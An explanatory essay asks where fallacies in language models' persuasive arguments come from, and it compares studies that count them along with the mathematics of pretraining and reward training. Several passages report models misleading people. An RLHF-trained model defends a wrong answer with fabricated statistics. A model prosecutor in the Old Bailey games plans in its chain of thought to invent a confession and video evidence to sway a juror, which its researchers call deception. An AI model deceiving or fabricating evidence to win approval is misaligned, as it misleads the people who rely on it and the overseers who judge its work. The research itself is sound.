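# Where the fallacies in language models' persuasive arguments come from

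## What the question asks

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use language models to draft speeches, debate cases, advertisements and answers to contested questions, and the resulting arguments often contain fallacies, mistakes in reasoning that logicians have had names for since Aristotle. Mouchel, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation*, found fallacies in 21 of 100 arguments from an early version of ChatGPT, using another model, GPT-4, to judge them. One explanation is that models imitate fallacies in the human writing they learned from. Another is that models produce fallacies of their own, either because training rewards whatever is convincing or because they reason badly when they answer.

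The question concerns arguments like one reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked a small model a question about open-access journals, which are free to read, and the effect of redirecting funds. The model chose the wrong one of two answers, that publishers would end up with more money, and defended it with what it presented as quotations. The quotations cite a 2006 study estimating that open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the UK economy and $16 billion a year to the US economy, and a 2008 estimate of $25.8 million a year for Australia. A human evaluator agreed with the answer and gave the statistics as a reason. Wen and colleagues class this statistical evidence as fabricated, though they do not mark which parts the model made up.

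Without its quotations the argument is short:

1. Open access adds large sums every year to national economies.
2. Therefore, redirecting the funds causes publishers to have more money.

The argument has two faults. The support for line 1 is at least partly invented, and line 2 would not follow from line 1 even if the figures were correct, because a gain to a whole economy could go to anybody, and publishers might well lose by it. This second fault is a false cause, a claim that one thing brings about another, made without grounds for the connection. Correcting either fault would leave the other in place, so there is no reason to assume in advance that they have the same origin.

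### Fallacies, fabrications and tactics

A fallacy is an argument whose premises do not support its conclusion in the way it claims. Mouchel and colleagues give the example of a speaker who has never had the flu and credits a daily vitamin. Both facts may be true, but they do not show that the vitamin prevented the flu. Another of their examples, which ChatGPT wrote on request, goes from one cannabis smoker who became successful to the conclusion that every cannabis smoker will. This is a hasty generalisation, and its premise may also be true.

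A fabrication is a claim of fact or evidence that the model made up. It is a false premise rather than a faulty inference. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) give an unusually clear example in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They had models play the prosecutor in games built from criminal trials at London's Old Bailey, none later than 1913. In a case about a stolen bag of clothes, the model told the juror about a handwritten confession by one of the accused and surveillance video from a public house. Neither was in the evidence, and the video could not have existed. But a real confession would have been good evidence of guilt, so the inference itself has little wrong with it.

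Some arguments are both fallacies and fabrications. *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026), which tests how well models withstand fallacies, describes an argument whose only proof is the prestige of a named person or institution, real or invented. If the name is invented, the argument is a fabrication as well as a fallacy. Distorted evidence is harder to classify. The same model prosecutor wrote that only one of the accused could get into the room where the bag lay, although a constable had testified that the key was on the outside of the door. Wei and colleagues call this misrepresentation and count it separately from invention. The fault is still in the premise, so it is closer to fabrication than to fallacy.

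Mouchel and colleagues write that fallacies arise from unsound premises, which would make most fabrications fallacies. The distinction between the two matters because studies count one and not the other. Wei and colleagues tell their judge, a language model, to list as false claims only specific new facts that nothing in the evidence supports: a named person, an object, a document, a date or a number. Conclusions from real evidence go on a different list, even if they are unjustified. An increase in their count of fabrications is therefore not direct evidence about fallacies.

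A persuasive tactic is any recurring way of trying to change a belief, whether sound or unsound. Wei and colleagues list 42 tactics. They class 31 as acceptable, including the use of data, logical argument and expert endorsement, and 11 as misaligned, including threats, rumours and false promises. The acceptable tactics also include appeals to fear, guilt and popular belief, while Mouchel and colleagues class appeals to emotion and popularity as fallacies. The same sentence could therefore count as an acceptable tactic in one study and a fallacy in the other. Persuasiveness is separate from both soundness and acceptability, since a fallacious argument can change a reader's support for a claim as much as a sound one. Anthropic, an AI developer, measured persuasiveness by asking people to rate their support for a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading an argument for it.

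### How a model learns to argue

Developers build a model in stages, and explanations differ on which stage matters. In the first stage, pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text, the corpus, and adjusts its internal numbers to give a higher probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next. This goal does not favour sound arguments. If a letter to a newspaper blames a crime wave on a new bus route, the model predicts the letter better by giving a higher probability to that false cause than to a careful explanation. This stage produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer requests.

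Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, trains the base model further on example requests and answers. Wen and colleagues used 531 examples, each containing an answer and an argument for it. The goal is still to make the example text more probable, so the model is still learning to imitate text, but now it is text that somebody selected.

Preference training makes a language model more likely to give answers that people, or a model of their judgments, prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their verdicts, and the language model is trained to produce answers that score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Wen and colleagues distinguish between what is correct, what a person short of time approves,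 and what the reward model scores highly. RLHF trains the language model only on the reward model's score. If hurried people accept a confident false-cause argument, the reward model can learn to score such arguments highly.

Reinforcement learning can also use an outcome reward, which depends only on the result. In the Old Bailey games, the prosecutor makes three speeches to a receiver, meaning the person or model whose belief it tries to change. Here the receiver is a second model acting as juror, which estimates the probability of conviction after each speech. The reward is the rise in that probability from start to finish, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The instructions tell the prosecutor to be honest about what it presents, but the reward doesn't depend on whether it is.

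### Two meanings of "the reasoning process"

Many models work through a problem in text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model playing the prosecutor in the stolen-bag case did this. After its first speech, the juror put the probability of guilt at 45 per cent and complained that there was no eyewitness or confession. In its next chain of thought, the model noted the gap, announced a confession in the accused man's handwriting, and estimated that this would raise the probability above 80 per cent, and it then followed this plan in its speech.

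Saying that the fault lies in the model's reasoning process could mean two things. One is that the fault comes from training over many earlier games. This model had already been through 100 steps of training with the outcome reward, which may have taught it that new evidence moves jurors, and the chain of thought may merely put that habit into words. The other is that the fault arises while the model writes its answer, perhaps because it loses track of what is in the evidence and what is not. The remedy would be a new reward in the first case and a better way of working while answering in the second.

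Reading the chain of thought is not enough to tell which it was. In another case from Wei and colleagues, the model lists the strategies it must avoid and says it will avoid them, then gives a letter a date that appears nowhere in the evidence. Training shapes the chain of thought just as it shapes the model's other text, and the chain of thought may or may not record the computation behind the answer.

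Wei and colleagues ask the more useful question of whether the model can tell that its claim lacks support. They call it deception when the model can tell and makes the claim anyway, and hallucination when it can't. They conclude that both occur. Hallucination is consistent with a failure at the moment of answering, but it could also come from training, which might weaken a model's ability to tell whether a claim is supported.

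### Three explanations

The imitation explanation is that models argue badly because they learned from human text that contains bad arguments. People generalise from single cases and credit vitamins for their health, and a model that predicts their writing well will reproduce those habits. If so, the base model should already make these errors.

The reward explanation is that training favoured convincing arguments, whether or not they were sound. A bad argument that won approval or shifted a belief would become more frequent, even if it was rare in the corpus. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) gives similar evidence about facts, since the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

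According to the reasoning explanation, the fallacies come from how the model draws inferences when it answers. It may fail to notice that a conclusion goes further than its premises support, much as it may make a mistake in a long calculation. Mouchel and colleagues propose a version of this explanation, hypothesizing that models produce illogical arguments because they do not understand fallacies.

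### What makes something a source

Calling something the source of an error means that the error would be rarer if that thing were different and everything else stayed the same. Wen and colleagues come close to making this comparison when they repeat their training but reward correct answers instead of approval, keeping the rest of the procedure the same.

"Rarer" refers to the fallacy rate, which is usually measured as the share of a set of arguments that a human or model judge marks as containing a fallacy. We can't tell from a single argument where its fallacy came from, but Wen and colleagues print what their model wrote about open-access journals before preference training. It gave the same wrong answer, without the statistics, arguing that publishers could spend subscription money even though open access stops them from collecting it. So this model could produce a bad causal step before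 anyone rewarded it for approval. That is suggestive, but two outputs on one question are very weak evidence about rates.

The change also has to remove the suspected source, not just add a cure. A reward that penalizes fallacies would probably make them rarer wherever they came from, just as aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin. This is a difficulty for the hypothesis of Mouchel and colleagues. They train models to prefer sound arguments to fallacious ones, and if this works, the models may have gained an understanding they lacked, or just an incentive to use the understanding they already had.

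An error can have more than one source under this definition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the corpus leaves a model with false causes in 5 of every 100 arguments, and that training on approval raises this to 40, mostly by reinforcing what the model already tries. Removing the reward for approval would eliminate 35 of the 40. Removing the false causes from the corpus instead may eliminate nearly all 40, because the reward would have little left to amplify. Both are sources, and because the two reductions add up to far more than 40, the blame can't be meaningfully divided into percentages.

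What each explanation predicts, if it were the whole story, is as follows.

| Explanation | Take unsound arguments out of the corpus | Stop rewarding approval or belief change | Make the model reason or check itself before it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Fewer errors, mainly of the kinds taken out | Little change; errors stay near the base model's rate | Little change, unless the corpus also taught the model to criticise such arguments |
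| Reward | Errors return as reward training goes on | Clearly fewer errors | Little change, or more errors, if the model uses the extra reasoning to convince |
| Reasoning | Little change, unless the remaining text teaches better inference | Little change | Fewer errors, mainly in arguments that need several steps |

The last column is the hardest to interpret because a self-check can fail in two ways. The model may miss the fault, or it may detect the fault and leave it in. We would expect missed faults under the reasoning explanation, while faults that are detected and kept are better evidence for reward. The final fallacy rate alone doesn't distinguish the two, so researchers also have to ask the model separately whether the argument is sound.

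## The theoretical case for imitation and for reward

The imitation and reward explanations each rest on a short mathematical argument about what perfect training would produce. A perfectly pretrained model would commit fallacies exactly as often as people do in the same situation. Perfect reward training would then shift those habits towards whatever scores well. Real models reach neither ideal, but the mathematics shows what each explanation has to assume.

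### A perfect imitator

During pretraining, developers minimise a quantity called the cross-entropy:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(y|x) log q(y|x)

Here x is the text so far and y is a possible continuation. The first probability, p(y|x), is how often y follows x in human text, and q(y|x) is the probability that the model gives it. The sum covers every possible continuation, and training averages the result over the contexts in the corpus. The cross-entropy has two parts:

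H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable people's writing is even to an ideal predictor. No change to the model affects it. The other part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p(y|x) log(p(y|x)/q(y|x)), which measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the text. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. The cross-entropy is therefore lowest when the model's distribution matches that of the text, and the imitation argument follows:

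1. Pretraining moves q towards p.
2. In some contexts people often write fallacies, so p gives fallacious continuations a high probability there.
3. Therefore, a model that matched p perfectly would write fallacies in those contexts as often as people do.

Suppose that 30 of every 100 letters about a new bus route wrongly blame it for a crime wave. A model that gives this false cause a probability of 30 per cent has a cross-entropy of 0.61 (using natural logarithms) on the choice between blaming the route and not blaming it. A model that gives it only 10 per cent does worse, at 0.76, and a probability of zero makes the cross-entropy infinite. Pretraining thus penalizes a model for making fewer errors of reasoning than the people whose writing it predicts.

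Instruction tuning trains a model to match the distribution of the examples. Mouchel and colleagues, for instance, minimise the average of −log q over 1,968 example arguments, with q conditioned on a topic and a side to take. If the examples had all been sound, a perfect imitator of them would write only sound arguments, whatever the original corpus was like.

In p(y|x), the context x strongly affects how often an imitator produces fallacies. Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018), in *Before Name-calling*, studied about two million posts on Change My View, a Reddit forum with strict rules for debate. Only 0.2 per cent were ad hominem arguments, which attack the opponent instead of the argument. But people answered one ad hominem with another in 15 per cent of cases, and the discussions with the most attacks were about religion, sexuality and gender, US politics, racism and veganism. A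 perfect imitator of the forum would therefore answer a personal attack with another about 15 per cent of the time, far more often than the forum's average of 0.2 per cent would suggest.

This makes the imitation explanation hard to test with a single fallacy rate. When a user asks for a persuasive argument for banning cars, the nearest human text might be a school essay, a campaign leaflet or a forum post, and people probably commit fallacies at different rates in each. If a model committed more fallacies than people do in a well-matched context, that would be evidence that something besides imitation was causing some of them. Fewer fallacies would not refute imitation, since the model may be imitating the better arguments it saw in instruction tuning.

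"Imitation" can also mean several things. A model may copy a particular argument, such as the one about vitamins and the flu, in which case researchers could hope to find the original in the corpus. It may match a rate, generalising from single cases as often as people do without repeating anybody's words. Or it may learn a pattern, such as the step from "this came first" to "this was the cause", and apply it to a product that went on sale after the corpus ended.

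The cross-entropy argument supports only the claim that models match human rates of fallacy, and only in contexts that the corpus covers. On a new topic there is no human frequency to match, and two models with the same loss on the corpus could argue differently. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica (2023), in *Humans in Humans Out*, argue that a model could even learn bad inferences from good ones.

### How often people commit fallacies

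Line 2 of the imitation argument is an empirical claim. Researchers have counted fallacies in several kinds of human text, but their counts vary so widely that much of the difference must come from how they counted.

The 0.2 per cent figure for Change My View counts posts that the forum's moderators removed for being rude or hostile. Habernal and colleagues recovered these posts and treated each one as an ad hominem. Crowd workers checked 452 comments, about half of which the moderators had labelled as attacks. The workers agreed with the moderators on 88 per cent and found 11 attacks that the moderators had missed. The sample was not random, so these 11 misses don't give an error rate for the whole forum. But if the moderators missed only one attack in every 100 ordinary comments, the true rate would be about six times the published one.

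The figure is very different on CreateDebate, a more loosely moderated forum where the person who opens a debate is its only moderator. *Dummy Grandpa, do you know anything?* (Patel, Mukherjee and Mondal, 2022) examined 265,000 comments from the site, and a classifier trained on the Change My View data labelled 31 per cent of them as ad hominem. The classifier was right about 83 per cent of the time on the Reddit comments, so false alarms could account for a good part of that 31 per cent, but this is less of a worry because its labels matched human judgments on 94 per cent of a sample from CreateDebate. A group of very active users made personal attacks in more than half of their comments.

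Neither figure measures bad reasoning very well. Vulgar insults were the most common type of ad hominem that Habernal and colleagues found, at 31 per cent, and someone who only calls an opponent an idiot hasn't made an inference that could be faulty.

Researchers can count the fallacies in political debates sentence by sentence. *Fallacious Argument Classification in Political Debates* (Goffredo et al., 2022) identifies 1,628 fallacious arguments in 31 debates from US presidential campaigns, using six categories: ad hominem, appeal to authority, appeal to emotion, false cause, slippery slope and slogan. *Argumentative Fallacy Detection in Political Debates* (Cantín Larumbe and Chust Vendrell, 2025) reports fallacies in 1,568 of 17,118 sentences, or 9 per cent, in a later dataset of such debates. For *Overview of MM-ArgFallacy2025 on Multimodal Argumentative Fallacy Detection and Classification*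 (Mancini, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2025), two trained annotators labelled two presidential debates from 2024. The count was 229 fallacies and 1,946 sentences without one, so fallacies made up about 11 per cent of the total.

Appeals to emotion made up 142 of the 229, and false causes only 16, fewer than one for every 100 sentences. The annotators agreed least about false causes, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. *Argument-based Detection and Classification of Fallacies in Political Debates* (Goffredo, Chaves Espinoza and colleagues, 2023) reports 232 fallacies in the 2020 debates between Donald Trump and Joe Biden, none of them a false cause. The candidates probably mistook a correlation for a cause at least once when arguing about the pandemic, so the annotators may have applied the label too strictly.

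The best-known count for news is higher. For *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019) had professional annotators mark 18 propaganda techniques in 451 articles. They found 7,485 instances in 21,230 sentences, or about 35 per 100. But 82.5 per cent of the articles came from outlets that a media-rating site classed as propagandistic. Just over half of the instances were loaded language or name-calling, which are persuasive tactics but often not inferences. Causal oversimplification, the category nearest to false cause, had 233 instances, or about one per 100 sentences.

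The annotators often disagreed here too. In the first round, the two pairs of annotators scored 0.30 and 0.34 for agreement on which passages contained a technique, where 1 is perfect agreement. Da San Martino and colleagues attribute this mainly to one annotator missing what the other saw. After discussion, the annotators kept 53 per cent of the passages that only one of them had marked.

The results of fallacy annotation can depend more on how the annotators work than on the text. In *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (2025), two annotators searched Italian social media posts for 20 types of fallacy and could mark overlapping passages. On average, each marked 5,532 passages in 58,490 tokens, or about one every 11 tokens. One found 147 false analogies and the other 92. For *MAFALDA* (2023), annotators relabelled 200 texts from earlier collections. Their labels agreed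 at least in part with the originals for 71.5 per cent of the texts, and they found fallacies in some texts previously labelled as having none.

These figures therefore support line 2. People often commit fallacies, and much more often in some settings than in others. But none of the figures gives a human baseline for comparison with a model, because the studies count posts, sentences or passages, while the 21 per cent that Mouchel and colleagues report for ChatGPT is a share of whole arguments.

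Other collections of fallacies can't be used to measure how often fallacies occur naturally. For *CoCoLoFa* (2024), crowd workers wrote news comments, each with an assigned fallacy or none. The examples in another collection, LOGIC, come from quiz and study websites, according to *Beyond Logical Forms* (2026), so its mix of fallacies reflects which ones teachers like to illustrate. Mouchel and colleagues used that mix for their training data and consider it representative of the real world, but nobody has shown that people commit fallacies in the same proportions.

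The quiz websites also show that human text contains criticism of fallacies as well as fallacies. Forums contain both too. *CoCoLoFa* describes an earlier dataset that relied on labels Reddit users had already given to comments. Depending on the context, a perfect imitator would reproduce either the commenter who blames the bus route or the reader who replies that correlation isn't causation. A model may therefore name a fallacy correctly in a quiz and still commit it in a campaign speech, and imitation alone would be enough to explain both.

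### What a reward adds

Reward training usually begins with a model that has already been through instruction tuning. Call its distribution π0. Developers want a new distribution, π, that earns more reward but doesn't depart too far from π0, since a model that departs too far may stop writing normal prose. The standard goal is to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y|x) r(x,y) − β Σ π(y|x) log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x))

In this formula, x is the request, y is a possible response, and r(x,y) is the reward for that response. The first sum is the average reward, and the second is KL(π‖π0), the divergence of the new model from the starting model. The positive number β weights this divergence, so a small β leaves the model freer to change.

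*Learning When to Think* (2026) derives the best possible π in a few lines. The probabilities must add up to 1, which adds a constant λ to the problem (a Lagrange multiplier). Setting the derivative with respect to π(y|x) to zero gives

r(x,y) − β(log π(y|x) − log π0(y|x) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving this for π(y|x) gives π0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β), multiplied by a constant that is the same for every response. Choosing the constant so that the probabilities add up to 1 gives

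π*(y|x) = π0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where π* is the ideal result and Z(x) is the sum of π0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) over all responses. There is only one such optimum. A proof in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) shows that any other distribution falls short of the best J by β times its divergence from π*.

The formula is older than language models, and physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution (*Exponential families from a single KL identity*, 2026). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets it as a way of updating beliefs, in which the starting model supplies the prior probability of each response and the reward serves as the evidence.

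The effect on fallacies is easier to see in odds. Take a fallacious response f and a sound response s to the same request. Dividing π*(f|x) by π*(s|x) cancels Z(x), and taking logarithms gives

new log-odds = old log-odds + (r(x,f) − r(x,s)) / β

The old log-odds come from the training data, through π0, and the second term comes from the reward. The same equation holds for the log-odds of a fallacious tactic against all other responses if the responses within each group all earn the same reward.

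Suppose that a model uses a fallacious tactic in 5 per cent of its arguments, that the tactic earns 0.3 more reward than the alternatives, and that β is 0.1. In the Old Bailey games, an advantage of 0.3 would mean moving the juror about 30 percentage points further. The old odds are 5 to 95, or 0.053. The reward multiplies them by e^(0.3/0.1), or about 20, which gives odds of 1.06 and a share of about 51 per cent. Other values give the following results.

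| Starting share of the tactic | No reward advantage | Advantage of 0.3, β = 0.1 | Advantage of 0.3, β = 0.05 | Disadvantage of 0.3, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 51% | 96% | 0.26% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 9% | 67% | 0.025% |

In this ideal case, the data determines which tactics the model starts with, and the reward changes how often it uses each one. Making the tactic ten times rarer at the start, perhaps by cleaning the corpus, would reduce its final share from 51 to 9 per cent. Removing its reward advantage would reduce the share to 5 per cent. The two influences add up in log-odds, with −2.94 from the starting model and +3 from the reward, but not in percentages. The last column shows that a reward from people who notice the fallacy would nearly eliminate it. The reward explanation therefore requires a reward that favours the fallacy.

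Reward training can make a fallacy more common even if it doesn't earn more on average. Suppose that sound arguments always earn 0.5, while fallacious ones earn 0.8 half the time and 0.2 half the time, so that the averages are equal. With β at 0.1, a fallacious tactic that starts at 5 per cent still rises to about 35 per cent, because the exponential weighting favours high rewards so strongly that the failed fallacies barely offset the successful ones. A study that compared only the average persuasiveness of sound and fallacious arguments could miss this effect.

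### Where the formula stops applying

Real training doesn't reach π*. Nobody can list every possible response to a request, and according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), only approximates the optimum. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) adds that many algorithms used in practice maximise a substitute for J.

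Training also works only on responses that the model produces, so a tactic that never appears in them never earns a reward, however persuasive it would be. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) approximated the ideal distribution with 8,192 sampled responses to each request. Even in a sample that large, a response with a probability of one in a million would have less than a 1 per cent chance of appearing. The starting share of a rare tactic may therefore matter more in practice than it does in the formula.

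Some methods drop the penalty. One of the four preference-training methods that Mouchel and colleagues compared, contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), doesn't use the starting model as a reference. The ideal result of maximising reward with no penalty would be a model that always gives the highest-scoring response, whatever the starting share. In practice, that response would still have to come up during training.

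The remaining difficulty is that the formula leaves a response at zero if π0 gives it zero probability. Language models rarely assign exactly zero, but *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that the probability of a long passage can still be astronomically small. With β at 0.1, a response that starts at one in a million needs a reward advantage of about 1.4 to reach even odds, which is impossible if rewards run from 0 to 1.

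But models put arguments together from parts. Suppose an argument combines three moves, such as an invented statistic, a false cause and an appeal to fear. The model makes each move independently 5 per cent of the time, and each adds 0.3 to the reward. Before reward training, all three occur together in about one argument in 8,000. If β is 0.1 and training raises the frequency of each move to 51 per cent, they occur together in about one argument in seven. A reader who compared the models before and after training would say that training had produced a new kind of bad argument, although the original model already made all three moves. The surveillance video in the Old Bailey case may be a similar combination, since videos and public houses are both common in modern text.

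Determining whether reinforcement learning ever does more than amplify what pretraining supplied requires experiments that compare models at different stages of training. The formula is not enough, because almost any argument has some probability under the starting model.

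## Counting fallacies in what models write

The most direct way to study models' fallacies is to have models write arguments and count the faulty ones. Researchers have done this in several settings, though with models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may argue much better. The counts are good evidence that models often commit fallacies without being asked to, but much weaker evidence about the cause, because the rate depends heavily on the prompt, the topics and the judge.

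### A hundred short arguments

ChatGPT's rate of 21 per cent was the lowest in Mouchel and colleagues' comparison of models. They gave each model 100 topics, with a side to argue on each, and had GPT-4 judge the arguments. Llama-2, a small model from Meta, committed fallacies in 55 of its 100 arguments, and a similarly small model from the French company Mistral did so in 38. The researchers then tried a prompt that defined fallacies, gave two examples and told the model not to commit one. The rates fell to 14 per cent for ChatGPT, 21 for Llama-2 and 18 for Mistral. With only 100 topics, chance could easily explain ChatGPT's improvement but not Llama-2's.

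Most of the improvement came from a drop in circular reasoning, in which an argument uses its conclusion as a premise. The table shows how many arguments out of 100 contained each type of fallacy. "Warned" refers to the longer prompt.

| Type | Llama-2 | Llama-2, warned | Mistral | Mistral, warned | ChatGPT | ChatGPT, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 29 | 5 | 21 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
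| Faulty generalisation | 13 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| False cause | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| All other types | 10 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 55 | 21 | 38 | 18 | 21 | 14 |

Circular reasoning accounts for 24 of the 34 percentage points by which Llama-2 improved, and for 19 of Mistral's 20. Without circular reasoning, the three models' rates are much more alike, at 26, 17 and 18 per cent before the warning and 16, 16 and 14 per cent after it. The warning barely affected false causes, which went from 11 to 10 across the three models.

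Circular reasoning may also be the fallacy least related to bad inference. The study concerned short arguments, and a model defending a ban on factory farming in one sentence might write that factory farming should be banned because nobody should allow it, an argument with no independent premise. When Mouchel and colleagues gave a version of Llama-2 relevant Wikipedia passages with each topic, its circular arguments fell from 29 to 12. Its faulty generalisations hardly changed, from 13 to 12, and its false causes rose from 3 to 5. The passages gave the model facts to use as premises, but there is no sign that it drew conclusions from them more carefully.

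All three explanations can account for the effect of the warning. On the imitation explanation, the model writes as people would in the same context, and people who have just read a lesson on fallacies presumably commit fewer. On the reward explanation, preference training taught the model to do what users ask, and this user asked for a sound argument. On the reasoning explanation, the warning made the model run a check it would otherwise have skipped. The result counts against the idea that these models lack any understanding of fallacies, since a definition and two examples could hardly have taught them much.

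### Training a model to avoid fallacies

Mouchel and colleagues then trained Llama-2 and Mistral to argue better. They first instruction-tuned the models on their 1,968 example arguments, each 5 to 20 words long, and tested them on 400 items. Only 1 per cent of Llama-2's arguments were now circular, but 27.5 per cent were faulty generalisations, and the overall fallacy rate was 34.5 per cent. The researchers assumed that the examples contained no fallacies, and they mention this as a possible weakness. If many of the examples were sweeping one-line claims, the model may have learned to write more of them. Running the same judge over the examples would be an easy way to check.

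The next step was preference training. ChatGPT wrote four fallacious counterparts to every example, which gave 7,872 pairs of a preferred and a rejected argument. Four standard methods reduced Llama-2's fallacy rate to between 26 and 31 per cent. The researchers' own method, fallacy-informed preference optimisation (FIPO), reduced it to 17 per cent by adding a second task. During training the model also has to classify each argument, either as free of fallacies or as one of 13 types of fallacy, and the quantity to minimise is

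L_FIPO = L_CPO + 0.3 · L_CLF

Here L_CPO is the loss for contrastive preference optimisation, and L_CLF measures how badly the model classifies fallacies. L_CLF weights errors on each type of fallacy in proportion to how common that type is in the training data, so errors on faulty generalisation, the most common type, get the most weight.

The whole improvement over instruction tuning came from fewer faulty generalisations. These fell from 27.5 to 7 per cent of Llama-2's arguments, while all other types of fallacy together rose from 7 to 10 per cent. Mistral's overall fallacy rate fell from 32.5 to 19.5 per cent, with faulty generalisations down from 23 to 9.5 per cent and other types roughly level.

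But this improvement did not carry over to new subjects. On 100 topics from another collection, Debatepedia, 17 per cent of the instruction-tuned Llama-2's arguments were faulty generalisations before FIPO and 18 per cent after. The overall fallacy rate still fell, from 58 to 45 per cent, mainly because arguments with irrelevant premises disappeared. One of the four standard methods, which doesn't teach the types of fallacy, did just as well at 44 per cent. A model that had learned to generalise carefully should have done so on any topic, so FIPO may only have taught Llama-2 to avoid a kind of sentence common in the original data.

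A model's fallacy rate can also vary widely with the topics it writes about. The instruction-tuned Llama-2 had a fallacy rate of 34.5 per cent on one set of topics and 58 per cent on the other, with the same judge. The choice of topics changed the rate more than the best training method did.

### When the assignment requires a bad argument

The topic matters most when the model has to defend something false. In an experiment from *Truth or Sophistry?*, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 wrote arguments supporting 400 debatable claims, such as that assisted suicide should be legal, and 488 false ones, such as that silicon is the most abundant element in the Earth's crust (it is oxygen). Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each argument was logically sound. It passed 94 per cent of DeepSeek-V3's arguments and 92 per cent of GPT-4's for the debatable claims, but only 25 and 9 per cent, respectively,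 for the false ones.

From logic alone, we would expect a drop. In the strict logical sense, a sound argument has true premises and a conclusion that follows from them with certainty, so its conclusion must also be true. Any argument for a false claim must therefore use a false premise or an inference that falls short of certainty. Even a perfect reasoner could avoid this only by refusing the assignment. Yet 120 of DeepSeek-V3's arguments for false claims passed, so the judge must have applied a looser standard or missed some of the faults.

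The assignment itself is therefore a source of bad arguments, separate from the training data, the reward and the model's ability to reason. The comparison is imperfect because the debatable claims and the false ones are about different subjects. A cleaner test would have the same model argue for oxygen and then for silicon. *Truth or Sophistry?* also counts made-up evidence as a fallacy, so its score doesn't separate fabrications from other fallacies. The assignment isn't the only influence, since DeepSeek-V3 did much better than GPT-4 on the same false claims. DeepSeek-V3 may reason better, or it may have complied less fully, perhaps by hedging a claim until it was easier to defend.

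This matters for any count in which models choose their own positions. In the open-access example, the model had already settled on the wrong answer, so its defence was almost bound to contain a mistake. A model that knows less will defend falsehoods more often, so its fallacy rate may be higher even if it is no worse at drawing inferences.

For the debatable claims, 6 to 8 per cent of the arguments failed, compared with 21 per cent for ChatGPT in the earlier study. We can't tell from these figures whether models have improved, because the judge was different and the topics may have been easier.

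### Debates between models

In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) simulated debates about the Ship of Theseus, the ancient puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. The puzzle has no right answer, so the agents were under no pressure to defend a falsehood. Each population had 140 agents running on the same model, either Llama-3-8B or Mistral-7B. Each agent held an opinion from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree) on a statement about the ship. In each exchange, one agent argued for its opinion, and another accepted, rejected or ignored the argument and could move its own opinion by one point.

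A classifier then labelled the arguments by type of fallacy. In populations that began with an even spread of opinions, it labelled almost half of the persuading agents' arguments as fallacies of relevance, whose premises have no bearing on the conclusion. It labelled roughly another quarter as fallacies of credibility, which appeal to authority or ethics. A later version of the study, published in *EPJ Data Science* as *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (Cau and Pansanella, 2025), concludes that agents frequently produce fallacious arguments.

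These shares may not measure how many arguments were fallacious, because the classifier may have had no way to label an argument sound. It was trained on LOGIC, the collection of quiz-website examples. All 13 of its categories are fallacies, and Cau and colleagues describe neither a threshold for "no fallacy" nor a check by human readers. Without such a threshold, a classifier of this kind assigns every text to a fallacy. The shares would then describe only which fallacy each argument most resembles.

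Repetition can also distort the count. In populations that began with only extreme opinions, fewer than a quarter of the statements from Mistral's persuading agents were distinct, so a few repeated fallacious sentences could make up most of the fallacies counted.

The prompts may also have contributed. The persuading agents had to support their opinions with "personal arguments", which is close to asking for irrelevant premises when the question is about the identity of a ship. The replying agents had to fill in a template that put the verdict before the reason, and theirs were the answers the classifier often labelled as circular reasoning, especially in the Llama populations.

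Most populations of agents ended up agreeing with whatever statement they were discussing, and the researchers explained much the same behaviour differently in two versions of the paper. In the February 2025 preprint, Cau and colleagues suggest sycophancy and point to the design of language models, which favours agreement. In the version published that August, Cau and Pansanella reject sycophancy and describe a selective process in which the agents find agreeable opinions more persuasive.

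### How far to trust the judges

Mouchel and colleagues chose GPT-4 as their judge partly because earlier research had put its accuracy at identifying fallacies at 86 per cent. The remaining 14 per cent matters a great deal when fallacies are rare. Suppose that a judge is right 86 per cent of the time, both about fallacious arguments and about sound ones. If t is the true fallacy rate, the measured rate is

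m = 0.86t + 0.14(1 − t) = 0.14 + 0.72t

A set of arguments with no fallacies would score 14 per cent, the same as ChatGPT's score after the warning. ChatGPT's original 21 per cent would correspond to a true rate of about 10 per cent, and Llama-2's 55 per cent to a true rate of 57. Such errors can also hide part of an effect, since FIPO's measured reduction from 34.5 to 17 per cent would correspond to a true reduction from 28 to 4. GPT-4 may have been more accurate than this on these arguments, or its errors may have been mostly in one direction, so the calculation only illustrates how large the distortion could be.

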